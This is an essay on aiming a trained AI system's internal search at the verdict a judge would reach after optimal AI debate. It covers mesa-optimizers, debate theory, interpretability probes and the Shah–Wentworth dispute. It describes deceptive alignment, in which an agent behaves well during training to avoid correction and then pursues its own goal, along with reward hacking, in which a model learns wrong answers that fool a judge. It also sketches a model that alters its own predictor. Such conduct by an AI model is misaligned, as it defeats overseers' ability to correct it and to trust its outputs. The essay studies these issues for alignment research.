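# Using the Judged Outcome of AI Debate as the Target of Goal Retargeting

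## Goal retargeting and AI debate, the two ideas that the proposal joins

Goal retargeting is a proposal in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers would find the part of a trained AI system that searches for good plans, if it has such a part, and edit the system so that the search pursues a goal they choose. In AI debate, another alignment proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and training rewards the winner.

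Debate can supply the goal that goal retargeting needs. Researchers could aim the search at whatever a judge would conclude after optimal debate, in which each side plays the best strategy available against the best reply. If a city wanted an AI system to choose the site of a reservoir, for example, nobody would have to write down everything that makes a site good. The system would look for the site that a judge would favour after hearing the best cases for and against it. Nobody appears to have published a full version of this proposal, so the links between its two halves are inferences, though each half has its own literature.

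### How a trained network can have a goal of its own

Programmers choose a numerical score for a neural network's performance, and a training algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps until the score is high. The programmers do not write the algorithm that the trained network runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what follows if that algorithm is itself a search. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through settings of the parameters, and so does a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. A bottle cap does not fit,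 however reliably it keeps the water in, because the person who designed it did the searching. The definition concerns the algorithm that a system runs, so good performance alone cannot show that a system meets it.

Training such a network involves two objectives. The programmers chose the score used in training, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The network's own search uses a criterion that nobody wrote, which they call the mesa-objective. The two can differ because training favours networks that behave well on the training examples, and many different criteria can produce the same good behaviour there. Their illustration is an agent in a maze that earns a reward for reaching a door, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't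 doors, the agent may head for the red objects, as skilfully as before. They also draw a looser analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, yet it produced humans, who pursue their own goals and sometimes decide to have no children.

The inner alignment problem is how to make the objective inside the network match the one used in training. The outer alignment problem is how to make the training objective match what the programmers want. In the maze, inner alignment fails if the agent pursues red things. Outer alignment fails if the programmers wanted the agent to find the exit but rewarded it for any door.

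More training may not close the inner gap. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent on a three-by-three grid whose base objective is to reach corner A, but whose internal objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. The trainers can modify the agent after each of the first two episodes but not later, and the agent can work this out. If it goes to B in the first episode, they correct it and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. The second strategy looks flawless during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it requires some strong conditions: the agent must have an objective that extends across episodes, understand the training process, and expect the threat of modification to end.

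The example also shows that a network can accurately represent what its trainers want, as part of its model of the world, while its search uses some other criterion. Hubinger and colleagues describe a route to alignment in which training changes the network's objective so that it "points to" that accurate representation. They saw obstacles to this, because a network that already models the base objective may become deceptive before that happens. Goal retargeting amounts to making the same connection by hand. The representation attached to the search is the pointer, and it determines what the search pursues.

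### Wentworth's procedure

The best-known statement of goal retargeting is Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that people who propose complicated alignment schemes often add that the scheme would work better with great interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network computes from its internal numbers. He argued that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme and set the network's goal directly.

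Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that the world favours certain high-level concepts, so a capable network will learn concepts close to the ones people use. Retargeting requires the network to have an internal concept of whatever people want to aim it at. Wentworth's examples of such targets are human values, corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction), what the user intends, and imitation of a human. The second assumption is that, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, training produces a general-purpose search process, which would find plans for a different goal if given one. The researcher Rohin Shah commented under the post that this second assumption is probably false for the systems that matter.

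Given both assumptions, the procedure has three steps:

1. Identify the network's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Identify the retargetable search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it optimizes for the concept found in the first step.

Wentworth expects the first step of the procedure to be more like writing the target in the network's internal language than finding a ready-made concept. This matters for debate because "what a judge would conclude after optimal debate" combines several ideas, and a network is unlikely to store it as a single concept. He also thinks developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still forming, or the system might become misaligned before they intervened. Experiments would have to show which targets a network can easily express, but he guesses that user intention or human mimicry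 would be easier than human values.

In the discussion below the post, he made the third step more precise. A capable search calls itself on smaller problems, and those calls should still be able to pursue their own subgoals, so only the "outermost call" gets the new target. In the reservoir case, the edit would change only the goal of the whole plan, and a sub-search for the cheapest pipe route would continue as before.

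Wentworth claims that this eliminates the inner alignment problem, because people set the internal objective themselves and no longer have to hope that training produced the right one. The claim depends on both assumptions and on interpretability tools that he presupposes but does not provide. He says that outer alignment remains unsolved, because somebody still has to pick the target. He would not want to try the bare procedure on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Ideally, the target would fail gracefully. The system should also cope with ontology shifts, which are changes in the basic concepts it uses to describe the world, or the target may lose its meaning. A debate verdict used as the target has to meet the same demands.

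### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems when people can't judge their answers unaided. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do it themselves, often by rating the system's attempts. Neither method works when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. Irving and colleagues therefore let the two systems keep responding to each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

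In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's error pass. In the original design the judge is a person, but to save human time, Irving and colleagues would have a model trained on human verdicts judge most of the debates.

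"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears about the beaches or the price of flights only if a debater finds them worth raising. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and the debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can learn something about a Go position by watching two strong players play one game from it.

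Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of the story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, they hope that two debaters who have each found their best strategy will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings. In their early test on images of handwritten digits, an automated judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. This result is encouraging for the logic of the game, but the debaters could not falsify the pixels they showed, whereas people who argue in sentences can make up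 a good deal of what they say.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. In this analysis, an algorithm H replaces the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, the answer to q is yes when ∃x H(q, x), that is, when some x makes the judge accept. This covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent can then give a reply y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening x holds up against every reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge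 with which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some number hundreds of digits long. Nobody could check them all, so Alice also states how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half Bob named, and because the range halves each time, they soon reach a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

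Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only". In the theorem, the theorist can design the judge to fit the problem, which is not possible with a human judge, and the judge never makes a mistake in its small task. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which later protocols for bounded debaters, including the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), are meant to relax.

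### From training signal to the content of a goal

Irving and colleagues regard alignment as "a training-time problem", and they designed debate to produce a training signal. The models hold real debates, a judge decides who wins, and the verdicts become rewards that change the debaters' parameters. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, though they add that it could simulate debates to strengthen its answers. Beth Barnes, who had run experiments with human debaters, told Daniel Filan in an interview that a single debate would give no particular reason to believe the winning answer. She expected correct answers from a model that had trained for a while on winning debates.

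Current work still uses debate in this role. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge voted eight times, the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that it lasted.

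The proposal to retarget a search on the outcome of debate uses the judge's verdict differently from training. In training, the verdict is a number used to adjust the model's parameters. The trained network need not contain any concept of a debate, and if it runs a search, the target of that search remains an open question. In a retargeted system, the verdict is the search's target. For each candidate site for the reservoir, the model would estimate what the judge would conclude if ideal debaters had argued over that site, without needing to hold the debate or have a judge read it. The search would then keep the site with the best estimate.

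Debate and retargeting each address a problem that the other leaves open. Debate offers an answer to outer alignment by giving people a standard they can apply to work they could not assess unaided, but rewarding a network by that standard doesn't guarantee that the network adopts it. Retargeting would install a standard directly but doesn't supply one. Not all the evidence for debate applies equally well when the verdict becomes the target of retargeting. The PSPACE theorem is about the verdict under optimal play, not about training, so it applies as directly to the verdict as a goal as it does to the verdict as a reward. The results of Kenton and colleagues concern the effects of rewarding a network over many rounds of actual debate, a process that a retargeted search doesn't go through.

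Combining retargeting with debate is slightly odd, because the people who discussed both ideas treated them as competitors. Wentworth listed as a merit of retargeting that "We're not playing two Mysterious Black Boxes against each other", which is a fair description of debate. Shah preferred schemes such as debate because they can use weak interpretability tools. A debater that can establish only which neurons are active in its opponent can still tell the judge that the opponent seems to be thinking about how to make pathogens. Retargeting cannot use such a crude tool. Using a debate verdict as the target therefore gives up debate's advantage, because researchers must first find the target concept and the search process with the powerful tools that Wentworth assumes.

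The published ideas closest to the proposal are older attempts to define a goal through a process of thought. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper six years later, gave what he believed to be the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. *Humans Reflecting on HRH* considers a goal defined as the output of a very long deliberation, and warns that the best reflection people could achieve might still not converge to human values. Replacing reflection with debate gives the process explicit rules, a named judge, and a body of theory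 about what the best arguments can establish.

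## What "the verdict after optimal debate" means as a goal

A search needs a target that gives every candidate plan a definite value. "What a judge would conclude after optimal debate" does this only once someone specifies the debate, the judge and the form of the conclusion. Most of the definition comes from game theory, because Irving and colleagues already describe debate as a zero-sum game.

### The ideal verdict on a single plan

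Take one plan p, such as building the city's reservoir at a particular site. Alice argues for the plan and Bob argues against it. They take turns to make statements of limited length, and the debate ends after n statements. The judge then gives the plan a score between 0 and 1. Call this score J(p, s₁, …, sₙ), where s₁ to sₙ are the statements in order. Alice wants the score to be as high as possible, and Bob wants it to be as low as possible. The ideal verdict V(p) is the score that results if both of them play perfectly:

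V(p) = max over s₁, min over s₂, max over s₃, and so on, of J(p, s₁, …, sₙ)

Game theorists call this the minimax value of the game. The formula has the same structure as the chain of "there is" and "for all" in the PSPACE theorem, but it gives a score instead of a yes or no.

A two-statement debate with invented scores shows how this works. Alice can argue either that the site would reduce flooding or that it would be cheap. If she argues about flooding, Bob's two possible replies lead to judge's scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If she argues about cost, his replies lead to 0.7 and 0.6. Bob always picks the reply with the lower score, so Alice would get 0.3 by arguing about flooding and 0.6 by arguing about cost. She therefore argues about cost, and the ideal verdict is 0.6. The 0.9 score doesn't affect the verdict because Alice could get it only if Bob made a mistake.

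The same reasoning covers longer debates. The numbers of possible statements and turns are finite, so there are finitely many possible debates, and each finished debate has a score. When one statement remains, the debater whose turn it is picks the statement that gives the best score for them, and that score is the value of the position. The positions one turn earlier get their values in the same way, and so on back to the start. V(p) therefore exists even if nobody calculates it. Chess has a definite result under perfect play for the same reason, although nobody knows what it is.

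For debates in ordinary language, the calculation is infeasible. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible responses at 2 to the power of the response's length, which can run to hundreds or thousands. At a length of 300, that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The paper's algorithms avoid listing the responses by relying on an "oracle", an assumed routine that finds the best response to what the opponent has played so far. In practice an AI model would have to serve as the oracle, so the method depends on how well the model finds the best argument.

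A goal can be precise even when we can't compute its value. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal Christiano defined in 2012 to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

The definition allows for a judge who sometimes wavers, if the score is the probability that the judge accepts the plan, which is how *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first debater's payoff. It matters more that the debaters take turns. If they spoke at the same time, as in some variants that Irving and colleagues consider, perfect play might require them to choose their statements at random, and the value would be an average over those choices.

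Unlike the original game, the definition also assigns the sides. Irving and colleagues let both debaters argue for the same answer, and they count it as an advantage that the game doesn't create an adversary rewarded for fooling the judge. Here Bob has to oppose the plan even if it is excellent. Alternatively, each debater could name a site and argue that it is the better one. If the judge can rank any two sites, the best opening in the shortest version of that game is to name the best site. But that game doesn't score the other sites, and a search that compares plans one at a time needs a score for each.

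The retargeted goal is to choose the plan p with the highest score V(p). The closest precedent is a second definition in the Arbital essay on indirect decision theory, which applies idealized reflection to actions instead of whole possible worlds and has the agent take the action with the highest expected rating. The essay argues that actions may be easier to judge, because a person might have to think for a very long time, and become a very different person, to evaluate an entire world. A debate over one reservoir is similarly limited in scope, though the debaters still have to discuss the plan's consequences.

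### What somebody has to specify

The formula contains a judge, a set of statements and a number of turns, and people can fill these in differently. The phrase "the verdict after optimal debate" has no definite meaning until they settle at least the following:

- The question. "Is this a good site?" and "Is this site better than the one upriver?" may lead to different choices. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that people may answer a bare question about their preferences less accurately than one that also gives them a relevant argument to consider.
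- The judge, and the date at which the judge is taken. The judge could be a resident, a panel of engineers or a model trained to imitate them. People also change, so the definition has to say whether it means the judge as of today or as of the day the reservoir is full. The later date would allow a plan to score well by changing the judge.
- What the judge may consult. Drilling records could settle a dispute that a transcript alone cannot. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal, and that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never gets to see it.
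- The rules and the length. These include who speaks first and what counts as a refutation. Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough to win, even if the opponent made several other points, but they expect that some judges will find this unintuitive.
- The debaters' strength. The "best strategy available" could be the best one possible or the best one that a debater can compute in a given time. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debater with the right answer gets the larger expected payoff even under a time limit.
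- The treatment of ties, both when the judge is undecided and when two plans get the same score.

The holiday debate shows how much a single item, the length of the debate, can matter. Suppose the debaters have no better arguments than the ones about warmth and passports. If the debate ends after the two opening answers, the judge picks Bali. With a third statement, Alice's point about the passport, the judge picks Alaska, and with a fourth, Bob's reply about the expedited service, the judge goes back to Bali. Irving and colleagues would let the debate run until neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind, but a finite game needs a limit, and some debates will reach it.

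Their experiment with handwritten digits gives quantitative evidence that the rules matter too. Under the stricter rule, the lying debater had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Under the looser rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so the lie could change as the pixels appeared. The judge was the same under both rules. With four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates under the stricter rule and 59.7% under the looser one. With six pixels, it won 88.9% and 74.4%. The debaters were untrained and chose their pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the results approximate verdicts under optimal play. Few other experiments come as close to measuring an ideal verdict.

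The number of debaters can also matter. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models a group of AI systems that all know which of two answers is right. They commit to an answer in turn, and if they disagree, each then presents evidence for its own answer. Each system mainly wants the human to choose its answer and select it from among the systems that gave that answer, but it also slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The true answer is slightly easier to support. In equilibrium, all the systems give the right answer if their number is even and the wrong answer if it is odd. This is because the truth's small advantage decides the outcome only when the systems split evenly, which requires an even number. If the truth is instead slightly harder to support and the systems slightly prefer the human to be right, the result reverses. The model is highly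 stylised and its conclusion rests on very small preferences, so it is weak evidence about real debates. It does show that the two-player minimax definition cannot simply be extended to a panel of debaters.

### A fact, a prediction or a procedure

Even when all these items are settled, "the verdict after optimal debate" can refer to three different things.

The phrase can refer to a fact about a hypothetical debate. V(p) then has a value even if nobody ever learns it, and a model can be wrong about that value.

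It can also refer to the estimated verdict, the model's prediction of that fact. A model might predict, without working through the arguments, that a judge would reject a site, as an experienced engineer might. *AI safety via market making* proposes training a model for a similar task. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of a procedure, while a second produces text meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The hope is that if the prediction stops changing, it already accounts for anything the second model could add.

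Finally, the phrase can refer to a procedure that the model runs. The model could simulate Alice, Bob and the judge, let them argue for twenty turns, and take the simulated judge's score. But the simulated debaters would be only as strong as the model can make them, so their debate would not be optimal.

If a model only has to choose from a short list of sites, the difference between the fact and the prediction doesn't affect its choice, because it can't look up the fact and has to use its prediction either way. The difference matters once a plan can affect the model itself. Suppose one plan includes altering the model so that it predicts a high verdict for everything. Trying to make the prediction high gives the model a reason to choose this plan, but trying to find a plan with a high V(p) does not, because in an optimal debate Bob would point out the tampering.

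A target that refers to the procedure has a different weakness. If the simulated Bob always overlooks problems with the rock under a dam, sites with bad rock will get high scores, and those scores will be correct according to the target. If the target is the fact, the same scores are mistakes, and the model has a reason to simulate a better Bob. No experiment has tested this inference, but it suggests that the goal should be the fact, with predictions and simulations used only to estimate it.

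### Why aim at deliberation

Researchers could choose a simpler target, such as what people approve of now or a written list of values. The reasons for preferring a deliberative process come from the literature on indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes this approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

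Yudkowsky (2004) gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. He guesses that it's in box A and asks for that box, but it's in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says Fred's volition is for box B because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. A system that aims at present approval would give him box A. In an optimal debate, the debater arguing against box A would tell Fred that it was empty and, if the rules allowed, open the lid.

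The diamond is an easy case because Fred will discover the mistake as soon as he opens the box. But Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that once AI systems match or exceed human abilities on many tasks, people may find it hard to judge the systems' actions efficiently. People's present approval of a plan would then mostly reflect how it looks at first sight.

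Irving and colleagues suggest testing whether debate corrects first impressions by using questions that people tend to answer with a bias on their own, and checking whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three. This test would be especially useful for moral questions, where experimenters can't directly check who was right.

Yudkowsky's main objection to a list of values is that the programmers may get it wrong. He complains that people who propose building a few great moral principles into an AI include no way out if the principles are mistaken. A list will also leave things out. He argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that followed ten would ignore the rest, and might restrict people's liberty to protect them from harm. A debate doesn't need a complete list. If one of the proposed reservoir sites would flood an old burial ground,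 Bob can mention it, and the judge can care about it even though nobody listed burial grounds among the criteria.

He also wants the target to allow for moral growth, because practices that seem normal today may horrify people later. Yudkowsky's own proposal is to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, so it is based on people as they might become. Debate does less well here because the judge learns only what the debaters say. If the definition specifies the judge as they were in 2026, the verdict is also limited to what a person from 2026 could be persuaded to accept.

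That limit has a benefit. Yudkowsky sorts the results of such extrapolation by how hard they would be to explain to the person as they are now, from readily acceptable to incomprehensible. A verdict the judge reached by reading a transcript shouldn't fall at the incomprehensible end. Christiano's 2012 proposal is more at risk of producing an incomprehensible result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it as follows. A mathematical model of one human brain spends centuries in a specified environment reflecting on what is good, and the goal is whatever utility function it comes up with. A judge who reads for an afternoon will stay much closer to ordinary human opinion than that model would.

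The drawback of a deliberative target is that nobody can observe it. Developers can find out whether people approve of a plan by asking them, but they can't find out its ideal verdict, because the debaters in a real debate are imperfect. They therefore have no correct verdicts against which to grade the model's estimates. The number of debates and estimates needed also grows quickly. For a system that acts step by step, Irving and colleagues expect to need one debate for each action in training, and a search would need an estimate for every plan it considers.

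A minimax value also lacks a safeguard that Yudkowsky wanted. If a person's extrapolated wishes turned out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, his AI would leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. V(p) is always a number, however confused the judge may be at the end, so extra rules, such as rules for ties, are needed to show that the debate failed to settle the question.

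### Three plans and three gaps

Suppose the city has to choose between three sites, A, B and C. The numbers below are invented and range from 0 to 1. Present approval is how good the judge thinks each plan is before hearing any arguments.

| Plan | Present approval | Estimated verdict | Ideal verdict | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
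| C | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Plan with the highest score | A | A | C | B |

Site A is close to the city and looks cheap, but the rock beneath it would let the water drain away. A perfect opponent would find the evidence for this and explain it to the judge, so the ideal verdict is only 0.20. The model doesn't find that evidence, so its estimate stays at 0.88. Site B is a sound but unremarkable choice. Site C sounds odd at first, but the persuasive case for it rests on a false assumption about future rainfall that the judge finds obvious. Bob can't change the judge's mind within the limits of the debate.

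A search that uses the model's estimates chooses A, as present approval would. A search that used the ideal verdicts would choose C. The best plan is B. The model's estimates for B and C are exactly right, but the search picks the plan with the highest score, so a single large error in the estimate for A is enough to make it choose A.

The Arbital essay predicts that an agent will behave sensibly when it is uncertain about the outcome of reflection. This would help if the model recognised its uncertainty, but the model in the table has no doubt about the ideal verdict on A. If it instead thought that verdict was equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.88, its expected verdict would be 0.54, and the search would drop A and choose C.

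Three gaps separate a good plan from the number that an edited search would follow. This division, like the numbers, is invented for this analysis.

The gap between true benefit and the ideal verdict, 0.45 for site C, comes from the judge and the limits of the debate. A more capable model wouldn't close it, because the ideal verdict already assumes perfect debaters. The gap between the ideal verdict and the model's estimate, 0.68 for site A, comes from the model's failure to foresee Bob's best argument. A judge who was never wrong would lower the ideal verdict on C to 0.40, but the search would still choose A while the model overlooked the problem with the rock. If the model foresaw Bob's argument but the judge stayed the same, the city would get site C, whose true benefit of 0.40 is more than A's 0.10 but half of B's.

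The remaining gap is between the estimated verdict and the representation that the researchers actually attach to the search. The table has no column for this gap because it depends on what they find inside the network. They might mistakenly attach the search to a representation of present approval, or to one of how persuasive an argument sounds. In this example, a search attached to present approval would choose site A, as would one attached to the estimated verdict, so the system's choice would not reveal the mistake. The two searches would choose different sites only if the model learned about the rock and lowered its estimate for A. The correctly edited system would then switch to C, while the other would keep choosing A as long as the judge's first impression favoured it.

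## Finding the verdict concept in a network and attaching the search to it

To retarget a search to the ideal verdict, researchers first need a representation of that verdict inside the network. A trained model will contain one only if representing the verdict was useful during training, and it isn't obvious that it would be.

### A ready-made concept or a composed one

Wentworth guessed that user intention would be easier to express in a network's internal language than human values. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that a chatbot has to work out what its user wants before it can answer almost any request well, so training keeps correcting its representation of the user's intention.

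Training never directly corrects a model's representation of the ideal verdict, because no training example records the outcome of an optimal debate. It does teach the model about ordinary verdicts. A model that learns from text reads court judgments, debate transcripts and quarrels between strangers, and it predicts them better if it has learned how arguments change people's minds. A model trained by debate has an even stronger reason to predict how its judge will vote. But these verdicts all come from real debates, in which the debaters missed things. Training comes closest to teaching the ideal verdict when the debaters improve together, because tricks that only beat weak opponents stop working and the verdicts may drift towards the ideal ones. Even then, the model would probably represent ordinary verdicts well and the ideal verdict only vaguely.

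Researchers would probably have to compose the target from concepts the network already has, as Wentworth expected for targets in general. A language model very likely has concepts of a judge, an argument and a rebuttal. "Would conclude" is harder to express, because it requires working out what someone would believe in circumstances that never arise. "Optimal" is harder still, since it refers to every argument a debater could make.

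Combining concepts into a target also takes more than adding them together. Networks represent many concepts as directions in the space of their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and researchers can strengthen a concept by adding its direction to the activations. But a sum of directions leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. The directions for "judge", "plan", "rebuttal" and "accept" add up to the same total whether the judge accepts the plan despite the rebuttal or accepts the rebuttal and rejects the plan.

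Researchers need to find or build something like a function that takes in a plan and outputs the estimated verdict. A concept that only names the verdict wouldn't be enough, because a model may have activations that rise whenever a text mentions the outcome of a debate but no internal estimate of how well a proposed reservoir site would do in one.

### Near neighbours and the human simulator

If a model does compute something like the verdict concept, at least three other quantities resemble it: the approval the judge would give the plan now, the verdict after an ordinary debate between debaters of present-day strength, and whether the plan is actually good. All four agree on easy plans. For example, a plan to build a reservoir on a dry hilltop looks bad to the judge, would lose any debate, and is bad.

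Researchers often look for a representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. If most of the labelled examples are easy, a probe can score well by using any of the four quantities or some mixture of them, and adding more easy examples won't show which it uses.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the general form of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and its developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the system's internal state. They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. One translates what the system has worked out about the diamond. The other,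 the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The training examples can't rule out the human simulator, because the same trick would fool the people who label them.

The ideal debate verdict is a fact about what a person would believe, so a correct representation of it has to simulate a person. In the vault example, any such simulation is an error, whereas here the error is simulating the person at the wrong moment, before they have heard the arguments or after they have heard mediocre ones. The correct and incorrect representations may therefore share most of their computation, which would make them harder to tell apart than truth and belief in the vault example, though nobody has tested this.

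Researchers might target the truth by mistake instead of the verdict. For a question such as whether the rock holds water, that would be lucky, since people want the verdict only as a guide to what is true or good. But if the question is whether an old burial ground matters more than cheap water, what the researchers took for the truth could be the model's own opinion. They chose a debate verdict in order to leave such questions to the judge.

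### A test that separates the candidates

In theory, three kinds of question are enough to tell the four quantities apart. The examples in this table are all invented bad plans that look good at first. Each row gives the expected output of a representation of each quantity.

| Flaw in the plan | Approval now | Verdict after an ordinary debate | Ideal verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget leaves out the pipeline, which any opponent would notice | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
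| The rock leaks, and the proof is in old drilling records that ordinary debaters overlook | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| The plan assumes rain that won't come, and no argument within the rules changes the judge's mind | Good | Good | Good | Bad |

A representation of the ideal verdict should have a low value for the missing pipeline and the leaking rock but a high value for the rain. Researchers would also need the reverse cases, sound plans that look absurd until somebody defends them. Without those, a representation of "this plan has a flaw that someone could expose", with its sign reversed, would fit the table just as well.

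Researchers can easily get labels for the pipeline case by asking people what they think of the plan and then holding debates about it. For the leaking rock, they could plant the flaw themselves and hide the records from the ordinary debaters. They would then hold another debate in which the opponent has the records, and use that verdict as a stand-in for the ideal one.

Small games offer cleaner labels. In the digit game of Irving and colleagues, the true digit is known, the verdicts approximate those of optimal play, and the judge's guess from random pixels can stand in for first impressions. With six pixels, the verdict was wrong on about one image in nine, which provides the disagreements between verdict and truth that the rain case requires. However, a network trained on that game would learn only about six-pixel debates with one fixed judge, and it might not use the same representation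 for anything else.

Researchers can label a plan as having a hidden flaw only if somebody has found the flaw, so the hardest cases have no labels. The verdict after a debate between opponents as capable as whoever found the flaws will therefore match every label as well as the ideal verdict does. Better labels only mean that the opponents must be slightly more capable to match them. The two verdicts would differ on flaws that nobody has found yet, which are the ones people would most want the system's help with.

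Passing the test would show that the activations contain the right information, but not that the network uses it to choose a plan. To show that, researchers would have to change the representation and check that the chosen plan changes with it.

### Attaching the search, and the dispute over heuristics

If all this succeeds, the edit gives the "outermost call" of the search a new goal but doesn't change the heuristics, the rules of thumb that make the search fast by steering it towards promising plans. Training shaped these heuristics for the old goal. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah and Wentworth had a long exchange, mainly about whether the heuristics could work for a new one.

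Shah first said he doubted that the systems that matter will contain a retargetable search, and argued that debate can use weak interpretability tools while retargeting can't. He conceded that, under some background assumptions, the gain from weak tools might not reduce existential risk. Wentworth agreed that the choice between debate and retargeting depends on these points. He had already partly answered the first in his post, where he said that if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one may not be very dangerous.

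When another commenter asked why he doubted that such searches would appear, Shah said that the idea is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and that the arguments for it seemed weak to him. He also thought search would take too much computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans, and changing the criterion for the final choice may not change much.

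This constraint is tighter for a debate verdict, because estimating the verdict takes a lot of compute. If one estimate took 10¹² operations, an invented figure but a modest one for a large model, Shah's system could score only a thousand plans.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. He mentioned A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance left. Shah answered that he had such algorithms in mind. He said that retargeting an A* search requires changing the estimate along with the goal, and that good estimates are very specific to the goal. Wentworth responded that a program can generate its own estimates by relaxing the problem. For example, if it ignores the walls of a maze, it can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, wherever the start and exit are. He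 expects trained systems to contain general methods like this one, plus some heuristics that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

Shah then separated two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole system is one search with one fixed goal. Shah saw no reason for the heuristics in such a system to stay general, since gradient descent would fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the second, the system sets subgoals and passes each one to a search subroutine. The important choices then happen in the part that sets the subgoals, and Shah couldn't see how retargeting would work on that part. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind, except that many of the subgoals would come from the search calling itself on smaller problems. He introduced the outermost call to explain which goal to replace.

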